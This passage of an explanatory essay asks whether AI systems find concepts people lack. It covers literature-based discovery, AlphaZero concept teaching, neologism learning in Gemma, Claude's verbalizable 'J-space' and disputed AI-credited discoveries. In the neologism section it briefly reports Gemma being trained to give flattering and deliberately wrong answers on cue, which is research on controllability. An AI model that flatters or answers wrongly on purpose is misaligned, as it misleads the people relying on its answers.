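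Alien sampling spreads ideas over more subjects but keeps this bias, because every proposal must combine three atoms. One published example starts with the atoms for formal grammars, tests of whether explanations are faithful, and self-improving models. The resulting proposal has one layer for each atom.

Knowing which papers to combine does not solve the problem either. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models summaries of two papers and asked for the main insight of a later paper that had built on both. Another model rated each answer's similarity to the real insight from 1 to 10. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, and the much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. A score at that level typically means the answer has the right topic but misses the actual contribution. After training on this task with papers from before July 2023, the small model scored 34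 percent higher than Gemini 3 Pro on later papers, so the skill can be learned to some extent. A good idea that nobody has pursued may also score low, because answers are compared only with the insight in the later paper.

### The relations a vector leaves out

Swanson's argument depended on direction, since patients' blood is too viscous and fish oil makes blood *less* viscous. If fish oil made blood more viscous, the treatment would be harmful, but the same words would still appear together in the same papers, so a method based only on co-occurrence cannot distinguish the two cases.

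Wang and Luan (2026), in *Toward Auto-Research*, raise a broader form of this objection against representing a paper by a single vector. A useful analogy between two papers maps the problem in one to the problem in the other, and does the same for their methods. If the first method solves the first problem, the second method should solve the second. A single vector per paper discards these relations, so papers can be close together just because they share vocabulary. For example, a paper on circuits uses "mechanism" to mean a step in a solver, while a paper on aligning images uses it to mean a transformation of features.

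Their alternative extracts the parts of each paper and the relations between them, and accepts an analogy only if it preserves enough of the relations. This filter removed about 17 candidates for every one it kept. The method still relies on a language model for the final judgement, though, and the reliability of such judgements is in doubt. Idea atoms are more detailed than a single vector per paper, but a set of atoms also doesn't specify how the atoms are related. The writing model has to supply the relation, and Artiles and colleagues found that it sometimes turned the same three atoms into noticeably different proposals.

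### Why a spot on the map is empty

Only 1.5 percent of the 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms occur together in a paper. Another 79 percent are within at least one author's repertoire, but no paper combines them, and 20 percent are not within any author's repertoire. A missing combination needs an explanation only if there was some reason to expect a paper on it, and even then several explanations are possible.

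Researchers may not have thought of an idea because the relevant facts belonged to communities that did not read each other's work, as happened with fish oil. All of these methods are meant to find gaps of this kind.

The combination may also be impossible. Someone may have tried it and failed, and failures often go unpublished, so the literature looks the same as if nobody had tried.

Other combinations are possible but pointless. It would be easy to study whether cheese melts faster on Tuesdays, and the result would interest nobody.

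Researchers may also avoid a subject for practical or ethical reasons. HgZnTe contains mercury, which is a good reason to look for a different thermoelectric even if the prediction is correct. One of the overlooked connections Swanson identified concerned viruses as weapons. Artiles and colleagues warn that a low availability score does not distinguish ideas nobody has had from ideas a community avoids for safety. They therefore recommend using their method only on literatures where recombining published ideas carries little risk.

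Finally, the spot may only seem empty because the answer is in a paper outside the collection, or in one that everybody overlooked. Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, points out that many medical articles with unusual findings went unnoticed for years. Gaps of this kind can be filled by reading existing papers.

A map made from publications contains little information that distinguishes these cases. Filtering by a coherence score removes some impossible and pointless combinations, but the score is learned from published papers, so a sound idea that resembles none of them also scores poorly. In materials science, researchers can calculate some properties of a compound before anyone makes it. In most fields, though, the only way to find out why a combination is missing is to ask people who know the subject or to try it.

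## Concepts a model has that people lack

A concept unknown to people would be new in itself, unlike the missing combinations in the scientific literature, which consist of ideas people already have. The most direct attempt to find such a concept is in chess. Computers have played chess better than any person for decades, so they may rely on something people don't know.

### What people know and what machines know

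*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses $H$ for everything people know and $M$ for everything machines know. The overlap $M \cap H$ is what both know, and $M - H$ is what only machines know. Schut et al. argue that interpretability research has mostly tried to fit $M$ into the overlap.

A machine can outperform people even if $M - H$ is empty, because it may calculate more. Schut and colleagues set this case aside and count both new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as part of $M - H$, so it can include new connections between familiar concepts as well as concepts unknown to people. Their best-known example is move 37 in a 2016 game of Go, when the program AlphaGo surprised both the commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol. But AlphaGo also searched through many possible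 continuations, so we cannot tell from the move alone whether it came from a new concept or from calculation.

The chess program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations, so the overlap between its concepts and people's is evidently large.

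### Finding a chess concept without a name

AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues started with positions in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger should score about 61 percent against the weaker. Such positions probably involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.

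For each position, the search provides a preferred line of play and some worse ones. Let $z_t^+$ be the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ the activation after $t$ moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for a vector $v$ that solves

$$\min |v|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t$$

The constraints require the property measured by $v$ to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something. Minimising the sum of absolute values $|v|_1$ keeps most coordinates at zero, as in a sparse autoencoder. The zero vector satisfies every constraint as stated, so a working version also needs a margin. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

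No step requires a human label, but finding a vector is not yet evidence of a concept, because some vector will nearly always satisfy the inequalities if there are fewer of them than dimensions. One of the layers they used has 16,384 dimensions. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from two filters.

The *teachability filter* tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers collected more positions in which $v$ satisfied the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. The researchers then trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the others.

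Students taught this way improved more than those taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples achieved what had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations in self-play. They also improved more when tested on random positions, which suggests that some of the benefit came from general chess instruction rather than a specific concept.

The *novelty filter* compares activations from grandmasters' games with activations from AlphaZero's. The researchers extracted perpendicular directions $u_i^H$ from the human games and $u_i^M$ from the machine's, and used $k$ of each to reconstruct the concept vector:

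$$\min_{\beta}\Big|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^H\Big|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^M\Big|^2$$

A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts with a positive score for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1 percent.

This test of novelty is weak because the concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which gives AlphaZero's directions an advantage. Human games also show only what people play, and a player can understand an idea without ever having a chance to use it.

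### Teaching grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

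| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but that error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, any set of whole-number changes that fits these counts and this average has a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The gain is still probably not due to chance.

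It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may only have prompted them to look for counterintuitive moves. Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group that learned from random positions.

One puzzle shows what such a concept may be like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. This seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's king vulnerable because the pawn has advanced. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6.

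Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas. In another puzzle for the same concept, White gives up a pawn near its own king to open the position. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The results are decent evidence that AlphaZero uses familiar ideas in ways top players can learn from, but weaker evidence that a single new concept lies behind the examples.

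### From self-play to text

Schut and colleagues suggest that their framework could be used on other systems, but did not test this. Chess is unusually suitable because centuries of play provide a good estimate of $H$, ratings measure how useful an idea is, and the search supplies a better and a worse line for any position. Most subjects people write about have no equivalents of these. One could compare a language model's activations on its own writing with those on human writing, but a difference might reflect only style.

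AlphaZero's training also differs from a language model's. Self-play rewards AlphaZero for winning, so a good idea helps even if no person has had it. A language model learning to predict text is rewarded for matching what people wrote, so an insight that no writer had is useful only if it helps predict their words. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is closer to self-play, because it can reward a correct solution that nobody has written.

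The teaching test carries over most easily. It requires examples, a student and a way to score answers, but not a name for the concept.

### Inventing a word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word for a concept to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding. The word is in effect a soft prompt of length one, used inside an ordinary sentence such as "Give me a ___ answer." Training makes the model more likely to follow this request with responses that show the concept.

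Researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on a word for deliberately wrong answers. The training included examples of the word's use but no description of it. When they then asked the model what the word meant, it wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A model can invent a plausible definition, so Hewitt and colleagues tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. This *plug-in evaluation* measures how much of the difference between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples the description reproduces:

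$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{normal}}{\text{training examples} - \text{normal}}$$

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
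| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long descriptions did well for most concepts, but a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word. Gemini could have inferred some concepts from how Gemma answered rather than from its descriptions of the word, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

Some synonyms worked even though they made no sense to Hewitt and colleagues, who call them *machine-only synonyms*. In an early experiment with a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request reduced the median length of Gemini's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Another synonym Gemma proposed for the same word, "record", had no effect.

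The way two models respond to the word "lack" is a small example of a shared regularity that people had not noticed, but the concept the word evokes is brevity, which people already have. In most of these experiments, people chose the concept, so the method shows how a model might describe an unfamiliar concept but doesn't show how to find one.

They also trained a word for a less familiar concept, answers that Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. People can define this property exactly, but they would have trouble recognising it by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when the prompt used the new word, and 28 percent when it contained five examples instead. A new word can therefore convey a property that is hard for people to see. Hewitt says in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a short account of this research, that nobody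 has yet characterised when models can describe what they learned.

### What a model can put into words

Asking a model about a concept works only if the model can express it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of an activation are available for this, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small change to an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final activations at the same position and all later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

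$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates what an activation at layer $\ell$ usually contributes to the final layer. Combining it with the model's output vectors gives one direction for each vocabulary item. An activation that points strongly in the direction for "orange" makes the model more disposed to say "orange", now or later. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits and then copied an unrelated sentence, "orange" was the top reading at several layers.

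The researchers call sums of a few such directions the *J-space*, and these sums account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations. To test whether the J-space affects what the model reports, they split their vectors for various concepts into a part inside it and a remainder, which held about 93 percent of the variance. They asked Claude to think of an item from a category, then replaced one part of that item's vector with the same part for a different item. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the five most probable answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder scaled to the same size.

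Claude also uses information that is not readily available for it to report. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there, and changing them changed Claude's answer but not where it broke its lines. A model's description of itself can therefore be accurate and still omit information that governs its behaviour.

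The other 90 percent of the variance does not necessarily contain concepts people lack, since the sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and low-level bookkeeping. The method also searches only for concepts that correspond to single vocabulary items, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, so it can miss even familiar phrases of several words. A concept without a word would have no direction of its own in the J-space and would, at best, appear as an odd mixture of words. *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model, so other researchers can look for such mixtures.

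### Discoveries credited to models

Another approach is to look at what models discover. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company's biologists asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 Claude agents selected 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

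The finding is preliminary, and nobody knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the results are in a preprint that other scientists have not reviewed, and that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reported in October, and claims to have discovered only the pattern beside it.

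Even this claim is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that his group had studied the system for four years and found the pattern more than a year earlier. The group had not published its results but had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worries that this material ended up in Claude's training, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

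If Mestre's account is right, people already knew about the pattern even though it was missing from the literature, whether or not any information leaked. And if Claude found the pattern independently, it was still a new instance of something biologists understand well. Repeated DNA beside an enzyme gene is a familiar arrangement, and this instance was interesting because it resembled CRISPR.

OpenAI faced a similar objection after its researchers claimed to have solved a long-standing mathematics problem. A leading mathematician said he had been using the company's AI to work on the problem for some time, according to The Irish Times. Where the result came from is again a separate question from where its concepts came from, because an entirely new proof can use only definitions and methods from textbooks.

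A system can also get a new result by searching widely. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 5,000 attempts give a 99.3 percent chance of at least one success, even if the model's understanding doesn't improve between attempts. The model still needs a way to recognise the success, which can be a proof checker in mathematics and is usually an experiment in biology. People carried out all the laboratory experiments on Anthropic's enzyme system.

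Reinforcement learning changes a model in response to successful attempts. This may only make the model use familiar steps more often and in a better order. It could also produce a new internal feature that represents how promising a step is, much as AlphaZero's network learned to evaluate positions. Either change would improve the results, so researchers would have to examine the model's activations to tell which had occurred.

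### Noise or a concept

A direction that affects a language model's output but that nobody can interpret may be a concept unknown to people, part of a curve that represents something familiar, an unlabelled feature for something ordinary, or noise. A sceptic can object that an unrecognisable concept would be indistinguishable from noise.

Prediction can distinguish them without anyone recognising the concept. Let $x$ stand for a text's scores on all the concepts people have thought to measure and $z$ for its value along the unnamed direction. Researchers could train one predictor on $x$ alone and another on $x$ and $z$ together, and compare their errors on new data:

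$$\text{gain} = \text{error}(x) - \text{error}(x, z)$$

Noise will not consistently produce a gain on new data, but how much a gain matters depends on what it helps predict. "Lack" predicts shorter answers in two models but nothing about the world outside them. A direction that improved weather forecasts or identified working enzymes would be far more interesting. A gain also doesn't prove that the concept is new, because $x$ might omit something people already know.

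The teaching test adds evidence that the examples belong together. If a student learns from some of them and then does better on the rest than a student who learned from random examples, the examples must have something useful in common. A failure is harder to interpret, since the concept may be real but too difficult for that student. If human students learned the concept, it would move from $M - H$ into $H$, possibly before anyone had a word for it.

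A study that convincingly showed a language model has a concept people lack would combine these tests. It would need to show that a direction predicts something checkable that known concepts do not, that changing the direction alters the model's answers accordingly, and that experts who study its examples improve more than experts who study random ones. Hewitt and colleagues worked with concepts that people had specified in advance, and Gurnee and colleagues worked with words already in the vocabulary, so neither study tested a concept that people lack.
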